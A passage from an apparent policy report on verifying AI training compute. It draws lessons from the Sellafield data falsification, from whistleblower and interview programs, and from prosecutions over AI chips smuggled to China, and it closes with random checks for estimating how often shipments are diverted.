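The Sellafield case also suggests that a company may produce false records even when it has nothing to hide. The inspectorate couldn't establish why the workers falsified the data. It blamed management failure and pointed to the tedious job, the poorly designed workplace and a logging system that was easy to manipulate, according to its conclusions in Nuclear Engineering International. Green Action argued instead that BNFL struggled to make pellets to its customers' specifications and had a commercial reason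 to pass bad ones. It cited a German inspection report that the customer's supplier had relaxed the permitted error from 10 to 13 micrometers. Whichever account is right, an engineer who finds logging restarts tedious could copy last month's figures into a compute record without anyone at the company wanting a false total.

### People as a source

According to Green Action, someone leaked the Sellafield falsification to the British newspaper *The Independent*, which contacted BNFL the same day BNFL informed the inspectorate. *Scandinavia, Ireland and Germany express anger at Sellafield safety lapses*, an article by the environmental news site edie, instead credits BNFL's management and the inspectorate with uncovering it. Both accounts could be true, since managers may already have been investigating when the newspaper called.

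Early official statements weren't reliable either. Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time that none of the fuel on its way to Japan was affected. But in May 2000, the minister told Parliament that four affected fuel assemblies were in Japan.

The case supports using staff as a source but also shows how long they can stay quiet. Green Action writes that the inspectorate traced the falsification back to 1996, three years before it became public, and Green Action itself dates the start even earlier. Three years of silence isn't surprising, even if several people know. If each of the five accomplices in the earlier example had a 10% chance of speaking up each year, there would be about a one-in-five chance that all of them were still silent after three years.

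Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs are one of the few parts of AI verification that a state could set up quickly, because they are fairly simple and have precedents. They suggest a narrow scope and a confidential channel, so that staff can report violations without publishing company secrets. Such programs can help with every part of the problem, including finding data centers that appear in no other record.

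Interviews let inspectors question staff without waiting for someone to come forward. If the staff who run a cluster disagree about what it was doing in March, inspectors know to examine that month's readings. Baker and colleagues think better lie-detection technology might make interviews more useful, but warn that governments could abuse it. Without it, the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie. Intelligence agencies could collect testimony without the developer's cooperation, but other countries would find it harder to check the agencies' claims.

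Some potential witnesses have strong reasons to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues list the suppression of whistleblowers among recent failings at leading AI companies, and discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. A verifier therefore can't treat silence as evidence that a report is true. A witness also usually won't know the total FLOP of a run. Testimony is most useful for deciding where to look. The verifier then needs a log, a meter or the chips themselves to establish how much compute the developer used.

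### Diverted AI servers

Criminal cases over smuggled AI chips are the closest parallel to compute verification, because the false records concern the same hardware that a verifier would need to count. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. If shipping papers name the wrong goods or buyer, a verifier who relies on them will count the chips in the wrong place or miss them.

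In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and concealed who would receive them. Investigators also traced more than $50 million in payments from China. The payment records are useful independent evidence because banks keep them, although investigators may have used them to confirm an existing suspicion rather than to discover the scheme. The guilty pleas establish the defendants' own part in the scheme, but the department's claims against other people in the same investigation were still allegations at the time.

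The quantities are large enough to affect compute accounting. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips. With the figures from the earlier examples, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% MFU, which is more than the EU's threshold.

In a second case, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 over the alleged diversion of AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The indictment alleges that non-working replicas replaced servers that had already left, so that inspectors would find the expected number of machines. If that is true, the equipment count matched the paperwork, but both were wrong. Running a task on the machines would have been a better test, because a replica draws no power and can't solve a timed problem of the kind Monfared and colleagues tried on AI chips.

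Prosecutions can't show how common diversion is, because they cover only schemes that someone noticed. Officials could estimate the rate with random checks, like those Duflo and colleagues used in Gujarat. If they traced 60 randomly chosen shipments to their final users and found every chip in place, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of shipments had been diverted, provided each check could reliably tell a working server from a replica.
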